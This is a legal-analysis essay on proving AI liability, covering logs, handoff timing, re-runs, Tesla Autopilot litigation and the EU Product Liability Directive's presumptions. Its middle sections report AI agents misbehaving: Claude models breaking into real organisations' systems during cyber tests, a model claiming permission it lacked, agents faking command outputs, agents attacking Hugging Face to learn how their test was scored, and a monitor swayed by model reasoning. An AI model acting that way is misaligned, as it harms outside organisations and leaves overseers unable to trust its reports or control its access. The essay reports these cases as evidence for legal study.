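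In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. The plaintiffs won without any presumption in their favour, but they had to fight for years over the evidence.

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the evidence about the missing data was an irrelevant "sideshow" that had prejudiced the jury. That evidence may well have affected the verdict, but nobody can say by how much. Judge Bloom upheld the award in February 2026, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

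Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in July with three other business groups, supports Tesla and argues that McGee overrode every safety feature and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, so the court could still reverse the verdict or reduce the award.

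### Why a handoff time does not settle responsibility

A handoff of control can involve at least four separate events, so there may be no single moment that determines who is to blame. The system may warn of a problem, and it may ask the human to take over. The human may then respond, for example by touching the wheel or pressing a button. The human also has to understand the situation, which may happen before the response, after it or never. Software can record the warning, the request and the response, but it usually can't record whether or when the human understood the situation.

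About 66 seconds before the crash, McGee's car displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The alert was unrelated to the parked Tahoe. According to one footnote in the summary-judgment order, McGee received no other alerts before the crash, but according to another, Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact and displayed a visual alert. The order treats both statements as undisputed, though they are hard to reconcile. Even with the data recovered, the order leaves unclear what the driver could have seen in the last two seconds.

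If a court treated the shutdown as the handoff, McGee would have been in sole control when the car hit the Tahoe. But he would have had only 1.65 seconds, in which the car travelled about 150 feet, to look up, understand the danger and brake. The handoff time, though accurate, would therefore be very weak evidence of fault. The better evidence against McGee is that he had agreed to watch the road the whole time and wasn't doing so.

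People can also act before they are fully aware of the situation. In driving simulators, people asked to take over from an automated system often put their hands on the wheel within a few seconds but may need considerably longer to steer normally. A log of when they first touched the wheel would make them look ready sooner than they were.

Sometimes the data provides strong evidence on a narrower question, such as who made a car accelerate. In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver blamed Autopilot, and the woman's family sued both the driver and Tesla (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver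 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). That finding does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal or establish whether a safer design would have limited the harm.

The home-care coordinator approved the medication change eight seconds after the agent passed it on. Those two times alone are not enough to show that the coordinator was careless. The handoff entry, at 14:02:41, might mark when the agent sent the request, when the tablet received it, or when it appeared on the screen. If the coordinator was busy with another patient's record, some of the eight seconds were spent switching records.

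The two times may also come from different clocks. The coordinator really had thirteen seconds if the tablet's clock was five seconds slow, and three if it was five seconds fast. An expert could compare the clocks only if somebody preserved the tablet or its synchronisation records.

A copy of the screen the coordinator had to read would be more useful to the jury than a more precise time. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person can read 32 words in eight seconds. That is enough time to read a request to move a delivery from two o'clock to three, but not to check a list of twelve drugs for a dangerous combination.

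The coordinator's other approvals that day would also be useful evidence. If the coordinator spent a minute on most requests and eight seconds on this one, the approval looks careless. But if the company expected 300 approvals per shift, eight seconds may have been normal, and the fault may lie with whoever set the workload. Even an approval that came after the change took effect could matter if the coordinator could still have reversed the change.

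### What software agents leave behind

An agent's interaction log can be much easier to read than a car's sensor data, because much of it is ordinary text. A good log would contain the standing instructions, the user's requests and any documents the agent received. It would list each tool call with its result, each request for permission and the answer to it. It would also identify the version of the model and the settings in force, since without these an expert may end up testing the wrong system. (Whether such a log can explain why the model acted as it did is a harder question, which the next section takes up.)

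No single party necessarily has all the relevant records. Suppose the home-care company's software sends the patient's medication list to the developer's model over the internet. The model replies with a tool call to change the delivery, and the company's software carries it out. The developer's servers handle the list and the command, but the developer may never learn whether the change took effect, what the coordinator saw or whether the patient was harmed. The company has those records, if they exist.

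The developer may not keep its part for long either. For businesses that connect their software to its models, OpenAI's default has generally been to delete prompts and answers after 30 days. Some customers can contract for *zero data retention*, under which the developer does not store prompts and answers after processing them. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this, because it leaves fewer places from which private information can leak. But the developer then cannot produce the log later, even if it is willing to cooperate.

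A court order may come too late or have nothing to preserve. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said that the order did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts, because the company did not store their data. If the home-care patient learned of the agent's role six weeks after the injury, a log kept for only 30 days would already have been deleted.

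The developer has even less evidence if the home-care company downloads a model and runs it on its own computers. The developer may not know that the company uses the model. It would still have its training records and could test the same version, but only the company could provide the medication list and the tool calls from that afternoon.

If the home-care company in the earlier trial example had deleted the backup medication list, the developer might have been unable to rebut the presumption against it, even if the agent had no defect. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring its customers to keep logs and share them after an accident, but a small developer that gives its model away can't insist on that.

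### What the law requires companies to record

The EU AI Act divides the duty to keep logs between developers, which it calls providers, and deployers. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must make it possible to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

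The 2026 omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An agent that changes patients' medication would probably count as a medical device, so a European version of the home-care company would probably get the later date.

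Even then, the duties would leave gaps. Article 12 states what logs are for but lists their contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. It does not expressly require a home-care agent to record handoff times or the screen shown to a human operator. The three articles also give an injured person no right to see the logs. And six months is short compared with the pace of litigation. The Benavides family sued almost two years after the crash, and the plaintiffs asked for the crash data two years after that.

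Section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act sets a more specific rule for vehicles with highly or fully automated driving functions, which let the driver stop watching the road in some conditions. Such a vehicle must store the time and its position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or the system malfunctions. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, must arrange for the data to be given to a third party who needs it to pursue or defend a claim arising from an accident involving the vehicle. The normal retention period is six months, or three years if the vehicle was in an accident.

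Section 63a requires separate records of when the driver was asked to take over and when control changed, and it gives the injured person a way to get both times. It does not require a record of what the driver saw or understood, and it would not have applied to a car like McGee's, because Autopilot required him to watch the road throughout.

A similar rule for software agents would help the home-care patient, but copying section 63a word for word would not be enough. Besides the handoff time, the patient needs to know when the medication change took effect, when the request appeared on the coordinator's screen and what the screen showed. The home-care company is best placed to record all three because its software made the change and displayed the request.

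## What can be shown about why a model acted

A complete log would show that the home-care agent changed the delivery at 14:02:10 and what information it had at the time, but not whether a defect led to the change. A developer that has to rebut a presumption of defect could offer five main kinds of evidence: re-runs of the saved model on the logged inputs, pre-release test results, the reasoning the model wrote as it worked, analysis of its internal activations, and training records.

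Some of this evidence is general, such as a score for the model's performance across thousands of cases, and some is specific to the incident, such as a re-run with the patient's medication list. General evidence is easier to produce but usually less useful for showing what caused a particular injury.

Two investigations from 2026 show how much experts can establish with privileged access. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, covers the Hugging Face incident. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another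 organisation to OpenAI's offices for six days.

### Re-running the incident

In a re-run, an expert gives the same version of the model the same inputs and sees whether it does the same thing. The expert can then change one input and run the model again, as the engineer in the earlier trial example did with the outdated and corrected medication lists. This comes close to the legal test of causation.

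Each list needs many runs, because a model can respond differently to identical inputs. Suppose the engineer runs the agent 100 times with each list. If the agent makes the harmful change 96 times with the outdated list and twice with the corrected one, the list very probably explains the change. If the counts are 30 and 28, the list makes little difference, and the developer has produced evidence that supports the patient's case.

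A single outcome can be misleading, and re-running the model can reveal what the log alone cannot. One of Anthropic's models stopped attacking a company's systems after noting in its reasoning that the company was real. When Anthropic re-ran it from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky. The rate fell to zero when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and rose to 100 percent when Anthropic inserted a statement that the target was real into the model's reasoning.

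Re-runs can also help locate the step that led to the harm. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that issues an improper refund. The step that issues the refund only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier. Shah's software re-runs the agent from each step and looks for the last one at which a fresh attempt still has a measurable chance of avoiding the bad outcome. The software worked on artificial examples with known answers, but Shah did not test it on real incidents. Asking an AI model to read the log and pick the responsible step is much less reliable. Shah reports that the best such method was right only about 14 percent of the time on a standard test.

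### Why a re-run may not match

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually by a weighted random draw. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and that at zero the model should always pick the most likely token. In practice, the outputs of models on shared servers vary even at zero. Shah attributes this to tiny rounding differences that depend on how many requests the server is processing together. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of one model on the same programming task at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens were identical, but the runs then diverged and ended with opposite outcomes.

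Two runs of a long task are very unlikely to match exactly. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an upper limit of *κ*^*L* on the probability that they match throughout, where each of the *L* decisions in a run has at most a probability *κ* of coming out the same way twice. With a 99 percent chance of a match at each of 500 decisions, the limit is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. A developer that fails to reproduce an incident exactly has therefore shown very little, and the court needs to know how often the harmful action recurs.

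The tools and websites that an agent used may also have changed. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) avoids this problem by using simulated tools that always give the same answer to the same request, so that any variation comes from the model. An expert could similarly replay the answers in the log, but if the model makes a request that the log does not contain, somebody has to invent a reply. Anthropic had another Claude model do this, and warned that simulated replies could not perfectly reproduce the original conditions. Connecting the model to the home-care company's live system would be worse, because the re-run could change a real patient's medication.

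Finally, the model may have changed or become unavailable. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that companies sometimes alter their commercial models without notice. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs to reconstruct an incident, including the exact model version, the complete inputs, the temperature, the random seed (a number that fixes the sequence of random draws) and the state of the tools. The investigator also needs access to the model, which is not guaranteed even when the model still exists. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved. METR could not query it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either.

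If a model runs only on the developer's servers, an outside expert can re-run it only while the developer still offers that version or agrees to provide it. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with suitable computers can re-run the model.

### What a 99 percent pass rate shows

Test results can show that a model is generally competent and that the developer looked for a particular kind of failure. They are weak evidence about a single incident, because a case reaches court only after something has gone wrong.

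Suppose the agent makes 10,000 medication changes in a year. In 50 of them, the home-care company supplies an outdated list, which leads to a harmful change each time. In the other 9,950, the information is correct and the agent gets 99 percent right, so its own errors cause about 100 harmful changes. The model's errors therefore account for about two-thirds of the roughly 150 harmful changes. The developer can truthfully say that its model is right 99 percent of the time, but a harmful change picked at random was still probably the model's error.

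If the agent were right 99.9 percent of the time, its own errors would account for about 10 of 60 harmful changes, or one in six. But if the company were also more careful and supplied an outdated list only twice a year, the model would account for about 10 of 12. The pass rate means little until the jury also knows how often the other possible causes occur. (A model error is not automatically a legal defect either, since the law does not require products to be perfect.)

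The size of the test also matters. In the trial example, the engineer found no errors in 200 sample charts. Even if those were typical of real patients' charts, that result is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5 percent, or 150 errors in 10,000 changes.

A steady average can also hide variation in individual cases. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-5 wrote tests for 43 software requirements in three separate runs. The success rate was close to 96 percent each time, but the number of valid tests changed between runs for ten of the requirements.

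A bigger problem is that developers test only for conditions they think of. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting clues about whether the environment was real. It built one after the incidents, and Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. Anthropic cautions that the rate is probably inflated because its automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, good results on the earlier tests would have been weak rebuttal evidence. A test that imitates the incident is far more useful, and an outside expert can run one without seeing the model's internals.

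### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the developer or deployer kept this text, anyone can read it, and it can look like a witness statement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first account of the incidents, from July, relied too heavily on such text. Anthropic concluded that the models had apparently attacked real targets by mistake, because they kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed.

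Further tests had changed Anthropic's view. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions, one at a time and without the surrounding conversation. The copies classified 79 percent of those results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the original model had clearly done so in its written reasoning for only about 1 percent of its actions.

Questioning a model afterwards has similar problems. Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a different company, said in 75 percent of trials that it had permission to access the company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission, the model said every time that it had none, so a lawyer could get either answer by choosing which question to ask.

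A model's reasoning can also sway whoever reads it. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when it could not. The reasoning might sway jurors in the same way, so an expert should probably examine the actions before reading it.

Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Such reasoning and answers are most useful when they refer to something others can check. If the home-care agent wrote that it was changing the delivery because of a particular drug, an expert could see whether that drug was on the list.

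Even the record of actions may need checking. METR found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts it studied, agents had faked the output of some commands. The fakes it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

### Internal activations and training records

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Anthropic used a tool that tries to interpret them by turning them into written descriptions. At 234 points in the Mythos 5 incident, the model's reasoning referred to its surroundings as simulated, but at 44 of those points, the tool's description suggested that the surroundings were real. Anthropic called its findings from activations inconclusive on their own, partly because the tool's descriptions can include made-up content.

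This analysis requires the model's weights, so for most commercial models only the developer, or an expert to whom it gives access, can do it. At present it might support what re-runs have shown, but a judge who screens expert evidence for reliability could reasonably exclude it if it were offered without other evidence.

Training records could show that a developer rewarded the wrong behaviour, but they often do not reveal a clear cause. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Ezell and colleagues describe a case from April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might together have caused the problem.

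The records did describe a training decision that a claimant would want to know about. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises meant to teach the model appropriate boundaries, for example by rewarding it for giving up on an impossible task. Anthropic released the other version, which its employees found much more usable. It now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. In a later experiment, training with a wider set of such exercises produced an average biased-reasoning score of about 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

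None of this explains a particular action in the incident, but it could help a claimant argue that a safer design was feasible. It would be weaker evidence of carelessness, because the tests Anthropic had at the time showed only a small difference between the two versions. A developer trying to rebut a presumption would have no reason to volunteer such records, so the claimant would need a court order to get them.

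### What outside investigators could do

METR had far more access than most litigants could expect. OpenAI gave it about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning, and nine OpenAI researchers answered questions. METR established the broad sequence of events and how the agents had worked together. It also concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored.

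The work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Three people could not read all the text, so METR relied on AI agents, which made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. The transcripts did not give a time for each action, so METR had to reconstruct the times. Its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

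METR also acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. An expert with access under a court order would not depend on the developer's goodwill. The home-care case would also cost much less to investigate, since it involves one agent and probably only a few tool calls.

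### When nobody has the explanation

A common argument for a presumption against developers is that they have the best access to the facts. This is usually true of evidence about the model, though the home-care company holds the medication list. But a developer may have the evidence and still be unable to explain why the model acted. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, argued that experts could struggle to prove fault or defect even if the defendant handed over its documentation, training data and logs. The 2026 investigations support this argument, because Anthropic had all its own records and its researchers still sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

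Morgan's damaged-freight example assumed that a carrier could find out what had happened to the goods. If nobody can find out why the model acted, a presumption cannot bring out the answer and only decides who bears the loss. A legislature may have good reasons to put that loss on the developer, but the developer's superior knowledge would not be one of them.

Defenders of the presumption can reply that it would still encourage developers to prepare for the next incident. A developer can save each version of its model, record the settings and test more realistic situations. It may even be able to make runs exactly repeatable. Shah found that a model handling one request at a time on a local computer, with a fixed seed, reproduced its output exactly. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for a limited period by default, and for longer if an incident needs investigation or the use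 is especially risky.

This reply is convincing for re-runs and tests, where better preparation would produce better evidence. It is weaker for activations and training records, because Anthropic kept extensive records and still could not find a root cause. Keeping more data also costs money and puts patients' privacy at risk.

The court may not always need to know why the model acted. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts look at how an AI system observably operates, including its safety features, and use that evidence to trace responsibility to the people who made it and used it. For example, an expert could test the home-care patient's argument about the outdated list by giving the agent lists with old dates and counting how often it stops to ask. If it nearly always stops, the developer has good evidence against that alleged defect, even if nobody can explain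 what happened at 14:02:10.

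## What the injured person should have to show first

To trigger the presumption in the home-care example, the patient must prove two basic facts: that the agent made the medication change, and that a change of this kind can cause this injury. A legislature could set a lower or higher requirement. If the requirement is too low, courts will presume a defect in many cases where the agent did nothing wrong, and if it is too high, the patient will need the same missing evidence to trigger the presumption as to win without it.

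The table lists four possible basic facts, roughly from easiest to hardest to prove.

| What the claimant proves | What the court could presume | Could the home-care patient prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm while the system was active | Defect and causation | Yes, and so could almost any client who fell ill |
| An obvious malfunction that caused the harm | Defect | Only if the change was plainly absurd |
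| Breach of a safety rule meant to prevent such harm | Defect or fault | Perhaps, with the developer's technical documents |
| A likely defect or causal link, and excessive difficulty in proving it | Defect, causation or both | The difficulty, yes; the likelihood, perhaps not |

When an agent runs all day, the fact that it was active when someone was harmed is a poor reason to presume that it caused the harm. Suppose an agent manages medication for 2,000 people, and 100 of them go into hospital in a year, five because of something it did. The agent was active every time, so the court would presume that it caused all 100 admissions. If each patient also had to prove the two basic facts in the home-care presumption, perhaps eight cases would qualify, including the five that the agent caused.

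The EU's Court of Justice was similarly cautious in a 2017 case against the vaccine maker Sanofi Pasteur. It held that French judges could infer a defect from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as how soon an illness followed an injection. But national law could not treat a fixed list of such facts as always proving causation.

### Who can use the new EU directive

The other three basic facts in the table appear in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces the 1985 product liability rules. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026.

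Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the home-care company's agent went on the market before December 9, the old rules still apply unless someone substantially modifies it. Under the directive's recitals, which explain its articles, a substantial update or a substantial change through continuous learning counts as putting a new product on the market. Replacing the agent's underlying model might qualify, but a routine fix probably would not.

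Only people can suffer compensable damage under the directive, although an heir, an insurer that has paid the victim or a body representing several victims can bring the claim. The directive covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- loss or corruption of data not used for work.

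Financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough on its own.

The home-care patient's injury clearly qualifies under the directive. Hugging Face is a company, so it could not use the directive for last summer's break-in. A person harmed by an agent still in testing might also have trouble using it, since the developer may not yet have put a product on the market or into service. Stanciuc reports that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers testing and development.

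### Article 10, paragraph by paragraph

**Paragraph 1** keeps the ordinary rule. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

Paragraph 2 requires the court to presume a defect in three situations. In one, the defendant has failed to disclose relevant evidence. In the other two, the claimant has to prove something about the product.

The claimant can prove that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk that led to the damage. According to the recitals, a product breaches such a requirement if it lacks the logging functions that the law requires. The AI Act's logging duties will probably not help the patient until 2028, when, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act takes full effect. Until then, the patient would have to rely on other rules, such as those for medical devices.

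A presumption based on a breach of a logging rule could also be of little use to the patient. A missing log function does not change anyone's medication, so the court might presume that the agent was defective, but that defect would have no obvious link to the injury. A breach of a rule requiring the agent to check that its medication list was current would help the patient much more.

Alternatively, the claimant can prove that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A home-care agent that ordered a hundred times the normal dose would be comparable, but one that made a plausible change based on an outdated list would not, because a pharmacist would have to study the chart to find the mistake. The claimant must still prove that the malfunction caused the damage,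 so causation can be disputed even when the malfunction is obvious.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues, writing before the directive existed, describe a hypothetical accident that suits this trigger. A cleaning robot fails to distinguish a colourful baby stroller from a similar advertising banner behind it, and hits the stroller. Proving why the robot's vision failed would take expert work that could easily cost more than the compensation for a slight injury. Under paragraph 2, the parents could argue that a cleaning robot that drives into a parked stroller has obviously malfunctioned, whatever the reason. Their other cases involve delivery drones and robots in education. A malfunction might be just as easy to show if a drone fell on someone, but there might be no single malfunction if a teaching robot gradually harmed a child's development.

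Paragraph 3 requires the court to presume causation once the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. The presumption would apply if the home-care agent had a known tendency to duplicate doses and the patient suffered an overdose. It is less clear whether a defect the court has only presumed under paragraph 2 counts as established. If it does, a claimant could use the presumption of defect to trigger the presumption of causation.

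Under the recitals, a court should also be able to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. Every copy of a model version is the same, so one successful claim could make it much easier for later claimants to prove a defect, though they would still have to show that the defect caused their harm.

Under paragraph 4, which matters most for AI, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but still faces excessive difficulties in proving them, even after disclosure. The main example of such a difficulty is technical complexity, and the recitals mention machine learning and the need to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must give reasons why proof is difficult but does not have to prove the difficulty.

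The home-care patient should therefore meet the condition about difficulty fairly easily, unless the developer offers a re-run that could settle the question. Likelihood is the harder condition because the directive does not define "likely". In a country such as Ireland, where the ordinary standard is more than 50 percent, "likely" must mean something less for the paragraph to add anything. In countries where the judge must normally be convinced, it could mean more than 50 percent and still help claimants a great deal. In the invented example at the start, where the jury saw a 40 percent chance that a defect in the agent caused the injury, the patient would fail if "likely" meant "more likely than not" but might succeed under a lower threshold.

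**Paragraph 5** gives the defendant the right to rebut all of these presumptions.

The coordinator's approval would not reduce what the developer owes the patient if a defect also helped cause the injury. Under Article 13, the injured person's own fault can reduce a manufacturer's liability in that situation, but a third party's act does not.

### What a defendant must do to rebut

Paragraph 5 does not specify how strong the rebuttal evidence must be. The recitals leave the claimant's standard of proof to national law, which will probably govern this question too, at least until the Court of Justice rules on it.

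Respectable arguments support both effects. The recital on paragraph 4 says the paragraph aims to help claimants while "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof", which favours something close to a bursting-bubble presumption. The wording of Article 11 also supports this reading, because a manufacturer relying on an exemption there must prove it, whereas under Article 10 it need only "rebut" a presumption.

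But section 292 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure allows the opponent of a statutory presumption to prove the contrary, and German lawyers generally take this to require convincing the judge that the presumed fact is false. Unless the new German law provides otherwise, the engineer's inconclusive tests in the earlier trial example would not rebut the presumption. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Sweden also regards the presumptions as a "de facto" reversal of the burden of proof.

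The directive generally forbids national rules stricter or more lenient than its own, so this uncertainty is a serious flaw. A developer could win in one country and lose in another on the same evidence.

### How far member states have got

Member states must bring their laws into line by December 9, 2026, and several will be late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no publicly known progress.

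Germany's parliament passed its law in early October, according to the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill on November 19 that would take effect on January 1, 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) gave November 25 as the planned date for the final vote. Austria had not sent a government bill to parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

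A directive binds governments, not private companies, so a patient in a country that has missed the deadline for implementing it cannot rely on Article 10 directly against a developer. Courts there must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may have a claim against the state.

Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Swedish and Finnish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the difficulty condition in paragraph 4. This may conflict with the directive, but it should matter less in AI cases, where claimants would often meet the stricter test anyway. A European business group has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. Guidance on the meaning of "likely", in particular, would help both sides.

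A more important difference for AI is the development risk defence. It lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might well rely on it if no available test could have revealed how its model behaved. Covington lists nine countries that have kept the defence in their laws or drafts, including Germany and Sweden, while Finland's draft leaves it out.

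### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission's 2022 proposal dealt with negligence, so it could have reached the home-care company and other deployers that did not make the product. Article 4 would have created a presumption of causation, but not of fault. The claimant first had to show three things:

- the defendant was at fault because it had breached a duty of care meant to protect against the damage that occurred;
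- it was reasonably likely that this fault had influenced what the AI system did or failed to do;
- what the system did or failed to do had led to the damage.

The court would then have presumed that the fault caused the system's output, and the defendant could have rebutted that presumption. In claims against developers of high-risk systems, only breaches of certain AI Act requirements would have counted as fault, such as those on training data and human oversight. A deployer could have been at fault if it ignored the instructions for use or gave the system data unsuited to its purpose. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

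If the patient could prove that the home-care company had carelessly supplied an outdated list, a court applying Article 4 would have presumed that the list led to the agent's decision, a link that is often hard to prove with ordinary evidence. Article 4 would not have helped a patient who could not find out whether the list was outdated, unless the company had failed to disclose evidence.

Restoring Article 4 as it stood would not be enough, because the proposal was also weak in cases where a human and an AI system shared control. According to its recitals, it was not meant to cover harm from a human's assessment and action when the AI system had only supplied information or advice. If the change waited for the coordinator's approval, the company could have argued that the agent only made a suggestion. The patient might then have needed the missing log entry to show that the directive applied.

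### A presumption for opaque systems

Hiller and Sewell, two American legal scholars, proposed in 2025 that courts adopt a rebuttable presumption of AI malfunction. It would apply when someone uses an opaque, advanced AI system to make consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor would then have to explain the system, since it is best placed to do so. Hiller and Sewell developed the idea mainly for discrimination cases and applied it to a lawsuit over AI in hiring.

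*Advanced* is the weakest of the three conditions. The home-care agent would meet it, but a simple scheduling program could make the same harmful change, and the patient would know just as little about it. The condition mostly leads to arguments about which software is advanced.

*Opaque* is more useful, but only if the rule specifies to whom the system must be opaque. Almost all commercial software is opaque to a patient, and some models are partly opaque even to their developers. A practical test would be whether an independent expert could re-run the same version on the recorded inputs. If the developer makes that possible, a court has less reason to presume a malfunction.

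*Consequential decisions* would cover medication, but it is unclear whether that means every medication change or only those that can cause serious harm. The developer could also argue that a human made the decision, because the coordinator approved it. A drafter could avoid that argument by covering systems that make or substantially influence a decision.

All three conditions describe the system and its use, not the incident, so the home-care patient could probably meet them by describing the product, without showing that the agent did anything unusual. This is a good reason not to use this trigger for physical injuries, where claimants can usually point to an event. It makes more sense for discrimination, because a rejected job applicant sees only the rejection, which looks the same whether or not the system was biased.

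### Res ipsa loquitur and the problem of control

American and English courts have long treated some accidents as evidence of negligence, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In the classic English case, *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, and the court held that the accident itself was evidence of carelessness. Traditionally, the doctrine applies only if the accident is of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence, the defendant had exclusive control over its cause, and the claimant did not contribute to it.

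The home-care patient did not contribute to the harm, and a harmful medication change often involves carelessness. The obstacle is showing that any one defendant had exclusive control, because all three had some control.

Many American courts now apply the control requirement less literally and ask whether the evidence sufficiently rules out other responsible causes. This would help the injured person if the company found its backup of the medication list and the list was correct, but not while the list was missing. Even when the doctrine applies, most states treat it as a permissive inference, though California makes it a presumption that shifts the burden of production.

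The equivalent rule in American product liability law works better when control is shared. Under section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the law, a jury may infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. The claimant must also show that the accident was not *solely* the result of other causes. A careless approval by the coordinator would therefore not defeat the inference if a defect also contributed.

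In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan proposes applying a similar malfunction doctrine to negligence claims. A claimant could reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model's behaviour closely resembled an intentional tort or crime, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety. Breaking into a hospital's computers would qualify, but making a plausible but harmful change to a prescription might not. The doctrine therefore fits the hacking incidents of 2026 better than the home-care case.

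### Would broad triggers make developers insurers?

Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, called the Commission's 2022 proposals half-hearted because they relied heavily on disclosure and narrow presumptions. He proposed strict liability for high-risk systems that society does not want to cause any harm, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. For systems that unavoidably disadvantage some people, such as those that score loan applicants, he proposed rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation. The same presumptions, plus one of fault, would apply to smaller companies and lower-risk systems.

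The home-care agent would probably fall into the strict-liability category. The patient would then not have to prove a defect, but would still have to prove that the agent caused the injury. Strict liability alone would therefore leave much of the 14:02:10 problem unsolved, and a presumption of causation would still be useful.

Critics object that rules this broad would make developers pay for harm that others cause. In the earlier example of 10,000 medication changes, the company's outdated lists led to 50 of the roughly 150 harmful changes. A developer strictly liable for every harmful change would pay for those 50 too. It could raise its prices or recover the money from the company, but the company would have less reason to keep its lists current if it expected the developer to pay. A right to rebut solves this problem only when the developer can get the company's lists.

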